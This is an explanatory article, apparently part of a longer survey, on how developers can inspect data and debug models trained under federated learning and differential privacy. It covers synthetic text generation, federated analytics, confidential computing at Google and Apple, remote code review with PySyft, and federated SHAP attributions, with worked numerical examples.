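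The experiment itself provided essentially no privacy. Its $\varepsilon$ was 9.99 million, because only ten phones took part in each round and the noise was too small to hide any of them. With $m$ phones per round, a clipping limit $C$ and a noise multiplier $z$, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of $zC/m$. The experiment used a multiplier of 0.01 and a limit of 0.1, which gives

$$\frac{0.01\cdot 0.1}{10}=0.0001$$

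A round with 1,000 phones and a multiplier of 1 has the same amount of noise in its average, so the images should be about as clear. But the noise in the sum is now as large as the biggest change a single phone can make. For an app with two million users, Augenstein and colleagues calculated an $\varepsilon$ of 2.38 for the high-accuracy GAN and 1.48 for the low-accuracy one. These values are projections, because the team did not train a GAN at that scale. Each phone belongs to only one of the two groups, so no user's privacy loss is the sum of the two values. If the filter sorted images instead of phones, most phones would contribute to both GANs and the losses would add up.

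### Letting a public model write the examples

The keyboard model from 2019 wrote sentences such as "looks like it are pretty weather when i". That is good enough to reveal a problem with splitting words, but not to learn what people talk about. Large language models write far better, but they are too big to train on a phone. Private Evolution avoids training them. A public model writes candidate texts, and the private data only help to choose among them. Lin and colleagues developed the method for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) extended it to text with a version called Aug-PE, which needs no access to the model's weights. Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, adapted the idea to text held on separate devices:

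1. The server collects candidate texts from a public source or a public model. It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The server sends the embeddings to the participants. Each private text counts as a vote for the nearest candidate.
3. Every participant adds a little noise to its votes, and secure aggregation reveals only the totals.
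4. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from every total and sets negative results to zero, which removes many candidates whose votes are mostly noise.
5. It draws the next generation from the remaining candidates in proportion to their votes, has a model rewrite some of their words, and starts again.

At the end, a larger language model writes more texts in the style of the survivors. Here is one round with 1,000 phones that cast one vote each, with a threshold of 60:

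| Candidate | True votes | With noise | After the threshold | Share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are we still on for lunch?" | 600 | 610 | 550 | 64% |
| "Happy birthday!" | 380 | 365 | 305 | 36% |
| "Why does my screen keep freezing?" | 20 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

Hou and colleagues tested PrE-Text with 1,250 simulated participants at $\varepsilon=1.29$ and $\varepsilon=7.58$. Small models trained on the synthetic text predicted the next word at least as well as models trained on the devices, and PrE-Text used about 100 times less communication per round. However, three of their four private datasets came from a public web crawl, and they acknowledge it is hard to know whether a language model was already trained on such text.

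*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem with new test data dating from April 2023 onward, and also changed how the votes are used. In its method, POPri, the public model writes several answers to each prompt, and participants score every answer by its similarity to their own texts. The server receives only noised totals of the scores. It pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the first. POPri therefore also learns from low-scoring answers, which Private Evolution discards. On abstracts of biology papers at $\varepsilon=1$, POPri closed 68% of the accuracy gap between the fully private and the non-private setting. Earlier synthetic-data methods closed 52%, and ordinary federated training with differential privacy closed 10%.

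Both methods need devices to take part repeatedly. Fre-E2T, the method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), needs them for only two short phases. Each device reduces its text's embedding to 20 numbers and works out which cell of a 20-dimensional grid they fall in. Two servers, which must not collude, find the cells that contain many texts and compute a noisy average embedding for each. A separate model then turns each average into a sentence, and GPT-2 can write variations of that sentence.

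Bao and colleagues measured precision, the share of synthetic texts that lie close to a real one, and recall, the share of real texts that have a synthetic one close by. On a collection of instructions to language models, at $\varepsilon=4$, Fre-E2T with GPT-2 reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.71. Aug-PE, which had all the data in one place, reached 0.98 and 0.60. On chats with language models, Fre-E2T reached 0.96 and 0.82, and Aug-PE reached 0.92 and 0.80. But the scores cover only common texts, roughly those with at least 100 near neighbours among about a million records. Even among the common instructions, 29% had no synthetic text from Fre-E2T close by.

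### Why better writing may hide a bug

The experiments with PrE-Text, POPri and Fre-E2T measured how well other models learned from the synthetic text or how closely it resembled the real text. They did not repeat the 2019 test of planting a fault and trying to find it, so they do not show whether the newer methods would do better at it.

Private Evolution can only select from texts the public model writes, and a good language model will rarely join "i" and "have" into one word. If a candidate text did contain the error, rewriting might remove it.

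Fre-E2T shows how strong this smoothing can be. On the instructions at $\varepsilon=4$, its precision rose from 0.25 to 0.97 after GPT-2 rewrote the sentences. GPT-2 had no access to the private data, so it cannot have added information about them. It probably turned garbled sentences into ordinary ones, which are more likely to resemble something a person wrote. Embeddings cause a related problem because they group texts by meaning. The joined words occurred in sentences on every topic, so those sentences would not form a group of their own.

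Ponomareva and colleagues recommend Private Evolution for inspecting federated data, but expect it to do poorly in fields the public model has not learned about. They also ask how a developer can write good prompts for data no one may read. Aug-PE's prompts for restaurant reviews relied on knowing the review categories in advance. Training the generator on the private data handles unfamiliar material better, and the survey finds that it nearly always gives the best quality given enough data and computing power. But current federated systems for phones can reliably train only models with fewer than 100 million weights. Trusted execution environments might allow larger generators, and Daly and colleagues have begun exploring synthetic data as another use for Google's new system.

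### Synthetic text at Google and Apple

Google already uses synthetic text for Gboard, though much of it contains no information from users. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model pick out public text that people might discuss on their phones, turn it into chats and write new conversations. A small keyboard model pretrained on this text predicted the next word in real Gboard data more accurately than one pretrained on a standard public dataset, with relative gains of 19.0% and 22.8%. A relative gain of 22.8% would raise an accuracy of 10% to about 12.3%.

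A developer can read all of the synthetic text, but it reflects only what the public model had learned and what the prompt writers assumed about phone users. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that later private training on real user data still improved the model significantly. The real data therefore contained something useful that the synthetic text lacked, and a developer could not identify it by reading the synthetic text.

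Google has since used small language models, trained on users' phones with differential privacy, to score synthetic sentences by how well they fit real typing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined such scores with results from live tests to give more weight to the most useful examples when training a model that corrects typing errors. A developer could also sort the sentences by score to see which kinds of text most resemble the private data, but the scores can only rank sentences that someone has already generated.

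Apple uses a voting method similar to Private Evolution for its email features. A language model writes messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and Apple sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with those of a few recent emails and reports which synthetic message is closest, with noise added. Apple learns which messages were chosen most often and can create variations for another round, for example by replacing tennis with soccer. It had used the resulting data in test versions of its software and planned to use them for email summaries.

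A winning message may not closely resemble anyone's email. If no candidate mentions badminton, the votes from emails about badminton may all go to messages about tennis. A developer who reads the winners might then conclude that tennis is popular. More rounds make this mistake less likely only if the variations happen to include badminton.

The choice of candidates also matters for privacy. A dishonest server could add a text that closely matches one person's emails and check whether it wins a vote. The noise should make a single vote hard to detect. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) describes eight attacks to test this protection in Private Evolution. Most of them plant candidates designed to attract one user's votes. According to the paper, no earlier audit of the method is known.

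### Faults that never reach the developer

In the voting example, 20 of the 1,000 phones had a message about a freezing screen, and the threshold removed it. Among a million phones, the same 2% would cast 20,000 votes, which would easily stand out from the same amount of noise. A small federation can therefore miss a rare fault that a very large one would reveal.

Some methods remove rare material on purpose. Bao and colleagues worry that a synthetic text might resemble an unusual private one even when differential privacy holds, so Fre-E2T leaves out cells with few texts. In their tests at $\varepsilon=4$, the probability that a rare text had a close synthetic neighbour was about one in 100,000. Removing rare material protects a person with an unusual illness, but it also hides an unusual error in that person's record.

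Common examples can be missing too. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of example it should have learned. A GAN trained on all ten digits might draw only ones and sevens, because these are enough to pass the discriminator. A developer who sees no inverted images therefore can't tell from this alone whether the data contains none or the generator failed to reproduce them. Ponomareva and colleagues note that checking a generator against the real data is harder in a federation, because the comparison has to run on the devices or use additional private statistics.

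The developer also has to know which data to examine. In both 2019 experiments, an ordinary statistic had already revealed a problem and suggested a filter: unknown words in one case and low accuracy in the other. A model that confidently gives wrong medical advice might not show up in any such statistic if its users never correct it. The developer could try many filters, but each new generator requires more training and uses up more of the privacy allowance.

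On phones, the developer cannot filter down to one person's data, because differential privacy would make synthetic messages based on one person look like anyone else's. But a hospital could train its own generator, add noise to protect every patient, and still release synthetic records that reflect its equipment or labelling habits. Comparing these records across hospitals would help the developer tell a children's hospital from one with mislabelled scans.

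Even a perfect synthetic example cannot show which real example caused an output. The model never trained on the synthetic example, so deleting it and retraining would change nothing. A developer could calculate its gradient and estimate how a similar training example would affect the model, but would not know how many such examples exist or who holds them. The developer can still treat the synthetic example as a clue and test it by changing part of the real system. In the handwriting experiment, the generated images suggested that the app was inverting its input. After the software was fixed, new images no longer showed the inversion.

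## Can a developer question data without reading them?

In both experiments with planted faults, an ordinary statistic showed that something was wrong before anyone generated an example. A developer can collect such statistics because the participants can read their own data. Each participant computes an error rate, a count or a histogram locally, and the server receives only the totals.

Google's engineers first did this to test keyboard models. *Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) describes how phones downloaded a candidate model, compared its predictions with the words their owners typed, and uploaded a score without changing the model, a method called federated evaluation. Federated analytics applies the same approach to questions that need no model. For example, Google's Pixel phones can recognise music playing nearby, but only songs in a database stored on the phone. To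 learn which songs people were hearing, engineers had several hundred phones at a time count the songs they recognised, and used secure aggregation to obtain the totals. The first database revision based on these totals raised song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones.

### Combining the scores

The server can't simply average every kind of score. Suppose two hospitals each test the same tumour detector on 100 images. At hospital A it flags 10 images, and 9 of them show tumours, so its precision (the share of flagged images that show tumours) is 90%. At hospital B it flags 90 images, and 45 show tumours, so its precision is 50%. The average of the two scores is 70%, but 54 of the 100 flagged images show tumours, so the precision across both hospitals is 54%.

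Accuracy doesn't have this problem. If $c_k$ of participant $k$'s $n_k$ predictions are correct, weighting each local accuracy by the amount of data gives

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{c_k}{n_k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k$$

which is the overall accuracy. Precision divides by the number of flagged images instead, so the $n_k$ no longer cancel. Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, measured the resulting errors in federations of four participants. With very uneven image data, one version of precision was off by up to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend that participants send quantities that can be added, from which the server computes the final score. In the example, the hospitals would send their counts of flagged images and of correct flags, and secure aggregation could hide the individual counts.

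Other measures require comparisons between patients at different hospitals. The AUC of a model that predicts deaths is the probability that it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. Each hospital can send a histogram of its risk scores for each group. Suppose the summed histograms show 20 of 100 survivors and 7 of 10 deaths in the high-risk half, with the rest in the low-risk half. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

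$$0.7\cdot 0.8+\tfrac12\,(0.7\cdot 0.2+0.3\cdot 0.8)=0.75$$

Narrower risk bands would make the estimate more exact.

Test results need protection too. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) points out that knowing whether a prediction was right can reveal the private label. If the model predicted that a patient would die and the hospital reports that the prediction was wrong, the developer can infer that the patient survived.

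### Accuracy by subgroup

Breaking a score down by age, country or hospital can reveal a problem that the overall figure hides. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) simulated two federations for predicting deaths in hospital. The first consisted of 12 care units in a Boston hospital, and its best model had an AUC of 0.908 for patients under 65 but 0.837 for older ones. The second consisted of 49 American hospitals, and the figures were 0.839 and 0.788.

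Tertulino and colleagues note that such gaps are common when age itself is a strong predictor. A model can often correctly rank an 85-year-old above a 30-year-old by age alone, but age helps less when everyone is over 65. A developer who saw only these numbers might instead suspect bad records for older patients. Missing tests could also contribute. Lactate, the least often recorded measurement, was available for only 13% of stays in the care-unit federation. The developer could ask for the share of missing lactate tests in each age group, or for the AUC in narrower age bands. Each answer would rule out some explanations, but only ones the developer had already thought of.

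Some data faults raise a model's score. When Tertulino and colleagues added counts of diagnosis and procedure codes to a model trained on pooled data, its AUC rose from 0.888 to 0.925. Hospitals assign those codes at discharge, so a doctor who wants a prediction on the first day doesn't have them. A developer would have no reason to look for this fault from an accuracy table.

A good score on one measure can also hide a bad one on another. One of the federated models had an AUC of 0.820, yet at the usual cut-off of 50% risk it predicted that 84% of the patients would die. It ranked patients fairly well, but its probabilities were far too high.

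In a federation of organisations, breaking down a model's results by site also shows developers whom to ask about its failures. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform for testing medical models at the sites that hold the data. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 41 models that outline brain tumours, using scans from 32 institutions. The models did well on average, but performance dropped at some institutions, and even the top-ranked model failed on individual scans. Staff at those institutions can open the scans and look for the reason.

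### Finding words that are on no list

Phones can count songs from a known list, but a keyboard developer looking for new words has no such list. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, solved this by building words one character at a time. Suppose the server has found that many unknown words begin with "srr". It sends those letters to a new group of phones, and those with a matching word vote for the next character. If "y" wins, another group votes on what follows "srry", and this continues until an end-of-word mark wins. Each phone randomises its vote before sending it.

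The search involved 15 million users and found words such as "srry", "yayyy" and "dragonborn". But the words it found made up only 16.8% of the unknown words that a test group typed. In trial runs on rare words already in the keyboard's vocabulary, versions of the method had found words that made up 77% to 92% of those words' use. Real unknown words are probably spread over many more spellings. Some of the other 83% must be names, typing errors and passwords that a developer shouldn't see, but some may be slang that the keyboard ought to know.

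The randomised votes also make the search less sensitive. If a million phones each add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a count, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1,000. If the server instead added noise once, after counting, the standard deviation could stay near 1, but users would have to trust the server with their exact data.

### Confidential federated analytics

Google addresses this by processing the data in trusted execution environments, where the processor encrypts the memory so that the operator cannot read it. In a check called attestation, a phone or another computer uses a fingerprint of the running program, signed by the processor, to confirm that the program is the expected one.

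Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) proposed the design in *Confidential Federated Computations*, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. It works as follows:

1. A phone selects the data needed for a task and gets an encryption key from a key service, which runs in a trusted execution environment.
2. The phone receives an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data, the privacy settings, and how often the programs may use the data. It checks that a public log contains both this policy and the key service's software.
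3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads both.
4. When a program on the server asks for the data, the key service uses attestation to identify it. The service releases the decryption key only if the policy lists that program.
5. Inside its own protected environment, the program processes each upload separately. It may extract words, or ask a language model to classify a text.
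6. The program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the results and adds noise. If it doesn't know the possible categories in advance, it also drops those with low totals.
7. Only the resulting histogram leaves the environment unencrypted.

Outsiders can read the log to see which analyses the phones will accept. Daly and colleagues warned in 2024 that this works only if the policies are simple enough for people to understand.

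Dropping low totals is necessary because noise alone would not protect someone who typed a unique word. The word's presence in the results would reveal that the person took part, whatever number stood next to it. In the simplest version, each phone contributes one word and the program adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The threshold $t$ must be high enough that a word from a single phone passes with probability $\delta$ at most:

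$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon(t-1)}=\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad t=1+\frac{\ln\!\left(1/(2\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-8}$, the threshold is about 19. A word from 30 phones will almost certainly appear, while a word from 10 phones has less than a one in 10,000 chance of appearing. If each phone may contribute ten words, its privacy allowance must cover all ten, and the threshold rises to about 200 by the simplest calculation. The developer can therefore detect a fault that affects a few hundred phones among millions, but not one that affects only a dozen.

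Gboard was the first to use the system. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The earlier character-by-character method took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. The privacy guarantee also improved. Against a server that inspected individual messages, the earlier method offered an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per phone per day, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. The new system offers $\ln 3$ per phone per week, which allows a factor of 3.

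### A language model that reads for the developer

Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones, transcribes and summarises recordings. Its developers wanted to know whether people used it for business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves, which meant that a person or a program had to read the transcripts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes their solution. Phones upload some transcripts from users who have agreed to help improve the app. Inside the protected environment, Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion weights, assigns each transcript to a category. The developers see only the totals with noise added, at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

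Developers can change the model's instructions without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise covers any answer the model gives. A question designed to single out one person would produce a count of 0 or 1, and the noise would mask the difference. The system also resets the model after every upload so that one person's text can't affect how it classifies another's.

Lagzdin and Ramage call the $\varepsilon$ of 1 a guarantee for each user, but in the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, it applies to each upload. The two guarantees are the same only if a person contributes one upload to an analysis. With five uploads, the simplest bound for that person is an $\varepsilon$ of 5, which raises the allowed factor from 2.7 to 148.

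For common topics, the classifier is likely to cause much larger errors than the noise. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recordings are medical consultations. If the classifier recognises 90% of them but also puts 5% of the other recordings in that category, it counts $180+490=670$ consultations. The developer sees 6.7% instead of 2%, while the noise would typically change the total by only a few recordings.

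A developer who knew both error rates could correct the result:

$$\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

People would have to label public or donated transcripts to estimate those rates, and the model may be more or less accurate on private ones. Cheu and colleagues give no error rate for Gemma in this role, and nobody can check its answers against the private text.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe a second use, in which a model inside the environment rates the summaries that the phone's model writes. For example, it might find that 8% of summaries contain a claim missing from the transcript. The developer could then have it sort these errors into wrong names, wrong dates and invented events, which would give a better idea of what to fix than an accuracy score. But the rater may miss the same errors as the model it is rating. Lagzdin and Ramage report no results.

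### Data from use and data from training

A list of popular Recorder topics describes what people do with the app. It doesn't explain what its models learned from. The examples so far differ in how closely the data are related to a model's training:

| Example | Data | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard model tests | Words typed on phones | The same kind of data, but not necessarily the same examples |
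| Gboard new words | Typed words missing from the vocabulary | The same source, used to improve later models |
| Pixel song counts | Recognised songs | Data from use |
| Recorder | Transcripts and summaries | Data from use |
| Hospital deaths | Patients kept aside for testing | The same hospitals, but different patients |
| Brain tumours | Scans from 32 institutions | 24 of the institutions had no data in the training set |

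These statistics can show where a model fails, but none of them come specifically from the examples that trained it. If the Gboard model suggests "tomorrow" after "see you", a count of how often people type "see you tomorrow" today helps explain the suggestion only if people typed it about as often when the model was trained.

Google's newest training system could in principle provide the exact count, because Gboard phones now upload their training examples to trusted execution environments. However, the access policy would have to already allow that count when a phone uploads its data. The decryption keys also expire, so a developer who notices a strange suggestion months later may find that nobody can decrypt the examples.

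### Why the questions run out

Noise protects people only if developers can't keep asking the same question. If they ask it 100 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers reduces the noise to a tenth. Using the same noise every time would not solve the problem because, as Eichner and colleagues explain, a dishonest operator could run the analysis with and without one person's data and subtract the results.

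The access policy therefore limits how often programs may use each upload. In Cheu and colleagues' example, the limit is one, so a new question about Recorder would need new transcripts. If a policy allows ten questions within a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, splitting it evenly gives each question 0.1 and ten times as much noise as a single question using the whole $\varepsilon$. Developers who can read the data can keep asking questions until they find the cause.

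Setting up a question about unseen data is also hard. For example, the developer has to limit how many categories one upload can affect. If the limit is too low, the program discards real information, and if it is too high, it adds unnecessary noise. The Google system can choose the limit itself by privately analysing a random part of the uploads, and it then uses the rest to answer the question. It aims for a limit that covers about 83% of uploads and trims the others.

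The categories are a bigger problem. If a developer asks the model to choose between meetings, reminders and notes, the results won't reveal that many people record birdsong. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need preset categories. It groups similar conversations, extracts keywords common to each group, and has a language model describe the group from the keywords alone. It adds noise to both the grouping and the keyword extraction to protect privacy.

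Stricter privacy settings produced fewer and less precise groups, and the descriptions covered fewer topics. In one comparison, language models used as judges still preferred the private descriptions to those from a non-private method up to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu suggest that common keywords make the descriptions more concise. Concise descriptions are useful for an overview, but a developer looking for a fault may need the unusual details that the method leaves out. Google plans to add this kind of grouping to its confidential system.

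### When the hardware leaks

The operator of a trusted execution environment can't read its memory but may still learn something by watching it. A program may take longer on some inputs, send messages of different sizes, or use different parts of memory. These clues are called side channels. On one type of AMD processor, writing the same content to the same place in memory produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell whether a value has changed. If side channels revealed the noise a program had added, the operator could subtract it from the published histogram. Both Eichner and colleagues and Cheu and colleagues say their systems do not yet protect against side channels.

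In 2026, Google presented a design that no longer relies on the hardware alone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how each phone sends a single encrypted message and the server adds the messages without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noised total. Earlier forms of secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several exchanges, a problem that *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) had addressed. The new calculation still runs in a trusted execution environment, where Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to discover new side channels, but a leak there would not expose any individual's data.

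Google plans to use the design for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Developers would receive metadata-based statistics on how well its classifiers work, while the content stays on the phone.

The additional protection limits what a developer can ask. In the Recorder system, Gemma can read a transcript because the environment decrypts it. In the new design, nothing on the server decrypts individual messages, so each phone must first convert its data into numbers. That works for error rates and counts, but to answer a question such as "What is this recording about?", the phone would have to run the classifier itself, and a phone can only run a fairly small model.

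### Sending code to the data

Hospitals and companies can use a more flexible method, because they have staff who can review a developer's questions. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, free software for what it calls remote data science:

1. The data owner publishes mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented values.
2. The developer writes an analysis and tests it on the mock data.
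3. The developer sends the code to the owner and explains its purpose.
4. The owner reads the code and decides whether to approve it.
5. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real data where they are stored, and the developer receives only the result.

Suppose a model mistakes tumour tissue for fat, and the developer suspects one hospital's labels. The developer could send the hospital code that compares the labels of its training images with the written pathology reports, finds tumours labelled as fat, and counts them by labeller. If one clerk had labelled 46 of 50 such images, the hospital's staff could check them. The developer could also send code that computes influence scores, and ask the staff to look at the highest-ranked images. Unlike most of the Google examples, these analyses would examine the data that trained the model.

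Mock data can cause errors because they contain only the irregularities their creator thought to include. If dates in some real records are in a different order, code developed on the mock data may misread them and produce a plausible table that the developer has no reason to doubt.

Privacy depends on the reviewer unless the code also adds noise. A table with one patient in a cell may identify that patient, and malicious code could hide private details in a number that looks harmless. A hospital can refuse code that its staff don't understand, or ask for a simpler version. Phone owners can't be expected to review code, so in Google's system their phones check the access policy and the public log for them.

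## Do feature explanations still work when nobody holds a reference dataset?

A developer who can't read the training data can still use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. If a model rates a patient as high-risk, blood pressure might add 12 points to the risk and age 5, while a normal heart rate subtracts 3. These scores show which inputs the model used, but they don't show where it learned to use them. Blood pressure could get the same score whether the model had learned from twelve hospitals or from one hospital's mislabelled records.

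Many attribution methods compare the input with a reference dataset, a sample of ordinary inputs that developers usually take from the training data.

### Why SHAP needs a reference dataset

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It applies the Shapley value to features instead of participants, so a feature's score is the average amount it adds to the output. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gaps from the reference dataset:

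1. It keeps some of the patient's values, such as age, and takes the rest from a reference patient.
2. It runs the model on this mixture, repeats this for every reference patient and averages the outputs.
3. It adds another of the patient's own values, such as blood pressure, and records how much the average changes.
4. It averages these changes over the possible orders.

If $S$ is the set of features kept from the patient $x$, and $R$ is the reference dataset, the average output in step 2 is

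$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})$$

where $x_S$ holds the patient's values and $r_{\bar S}$ the reference patient's values for all other features.

Suppose a model predicts risk by doubling a blood value. A patient's value is 5, so the output is 10. At hospital A the average blood value is 4 and the average output is 8, so the feature's score is 10 − 8 = +2. At hospital B the average blood value is 7 and the average output is 14, so the score is 10 − 14 = −4. The model and the patient are the same, but a doctor at A would conclude that the blood value raised the patient's risk, while a doctor at B would conclude that it lowered the risk.

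Both scores are correct, because the value is high for hospital A and low for hospital B. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) therefore recommends choosing a reference dataset that fits the intended comparison.

In *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration*, Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues (2022) produced the same reversal with a model that used American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided the records between two simulated data holders. About 90% of the people in the first set were high earners, compared with 3% in the second. For one person, marital status raised the prediction when the first set was the reference and lowered it by the same amount when the second was. They picked this example by hand and designed the split to be extreme, but they point out that real data holders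 could not compare their explanations to notice such a contradiction.

### Sharing one reference dataset

The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same reference dataset, which could come from public records or from a generator trained on the private data. Bogdanova and colleagues generated artificial records with random values and used the median of each feature as the reference. On five small datasets, this reduced the typical difference between the two holders' scores by a factor of 1.75 to 7. Some difference remained because their training method, which isn't federated averaging, gives each holder a partly different model. With federated averaging, everyone can run the same global model, so exact SHAP scores against the same reference would be identical.

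Identical scores can still be misleading. Suppose most patients have a blood value near 5, but a few reach 20. Random values spread evenly between 0 and 20 have a median of about 10, so a patient with an ordinary value of 5 would get a score of −10.

According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as its distribution matches that of the training data, but heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated data can distort the scores substantially. A federated developer can't check directly whether the distributions match, though participants could provide noised histograms for comparison. Explanations can also vary by chance, since different reference samples can produce different explanations of the same output (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

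### Averaging the participants' explanations

Hospitals can also use their real patients as the reference without pooling the records. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP score for a whole reference dataset is the average of the scores for its individual records. Each hospital can therefore calculate the average for its own records, and the server can combine the results. If hospital $k$ holds $m_k$ of the $m$ reference records and gets the score $\phi_i^{(k)}$ for feature $i$, the pooled score is

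$$\phi_i=\sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\,\phi_i^{(k)}$$

If A and B hold the same number of records, their scores of +2 and −4 average to −1. Pooling the data gives the same result, because the pooled average blood value is 5.5 and $2\cdot(5-5.5)=-1$. With 100 records at A and 300 at B, the score is −2.5.

Secure aggregation can compute this sum, so the developer could get the exact pooled explanation without seeing any one hospital's score, which can reveal private information. For example, anyone who has the model and sees A's score of +2 can work out that the average blood value at A is 4.

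Collecting the average of each feature and using that as the reference generally works only for linear models. Suppose the output is the square of the blood value, and two reference patients have values of 1 and 9. Their average is 5, so a patient with a value of 5 would score 0. But the average output for the two is $(1+81)/2=41$, so the correct score is $25-41=-16$.

*Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, found no mention of a federated version of SHAP for a reference dataset spread over several centres. The arithmetic for one is simple, but every hospital would have to receive the case being explained, which may involve another hospital's patient, and run the model many times.

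The average is correct only if all participants explain the same case with the same model. In *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, each participant instead computes SHAP scores on its own data, and the server computes them again on a central test set. Comparing the sites' scores can show that a feature matters more at one site than at another, but averaging them would not explain any particular alert.

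If two companies hold different facts about the same customers, neither can fill in the other's features on its own. *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (Wang, 2019) proposes giving each company separate scores for its own features and one combined score for its partner's. A credit-card company would then learn that a partner bank's data counted against an applicant, but not whether the reason was a low deposit or a missed payment.

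### Explanations that drift apart

The explanations can also differ because training on uneven data makes the participants' copies of the model diverge. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compared circuits in image models, where a circuit is the part of the network that recognises a particular class. When the data was spread evenly, different participants' circuits overlapped by about 0.80, where 1 means identical. When it was uneven, each participant's circuits stayed stable from round to round, but participants developed different circuits from one another. An explanation of a hospital's own copy may therefore not apply to the global model.

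One response is to train more than one model. In *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025) had the server group participants whose updates pointed in similar directions and train a separate model for each group. They tested this on five image datasets with 15 or 30 participants, varying which classes each participant held and in what proportions, but not the kind of image within a class.

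The explanations were heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most. With good grouping, the heatmaps had fewer highlights on irrelevant parts of the image, though Zuziak and colleagues describe this comparison as mainly a demonstration. The group models had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.96 on the participants' own data, compared with 0.24 to 0.60 for the single model, so the cleaner heatmaps may simply reflect better models. The method needs each participant's individual updates, so it would not work with secure aggregation.

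### Training the explanations to agree

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, keep one global model and try to make the participants' explanations of it more alike. In their method, xFedAlign, each participant does the following alongside ordinary training:

1. It trains a small surrogate model to imitate the main model on its own data.
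2. For each class, it calculates how much each part of the input contributes to the surrogate's output, averages this over its examples and scales the scores to add up to 1.
3. It keeps only the highest scores, adds noise and sends them to the server.
4. The server takes the median of each score across participants and sends the resulting global profile back.
5. The participant adjusts its surrogate so that its own profile moves closer to the global one.

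The method avoids a reference dataset by measuring each feature's contribution from a baseline of zero. In the blood value example, every hospital would get the same score of 10. But no living patient has a blood value of zero, so the comparison means little.

Each participant minimises three terms:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{imitate}}(g;\theta)+\beta\sum_c \text{JSD}\big(E^{(c)}\,\|\,\Pi^{(c)}\big)$$

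The first is the main model's usual loss, and the second measures how badly the surrogate $g$ imitates that model. The third compares the participant's profile $E^{(c)}$ for class $c$ with the global profile $\Pi^{(c)}$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical profiles and about 0.69 for profiles with nothing in common. If a hospital's profile gives blood pressure 70% of the weight and age 30%, and the global profile gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.02.

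Wasif and colleagues tested xFedAlign with eight participants and six public datasets. The models were small, with between 7,000 and 1.4 million weights. "Drift" in the table is the average divergence between the participants' profiles and the global one. For comparison, the second column shows the drift when participants explain the model separately. All figures are for very uneven data:

| Dataset | Drift, separate explanations | Drift, xFedAlign | Accuracy, federated averaging | Accuracy, xFedAlign |
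|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.110 | 0.076 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.263 | 0.166 | 70.7% | 71.0% |
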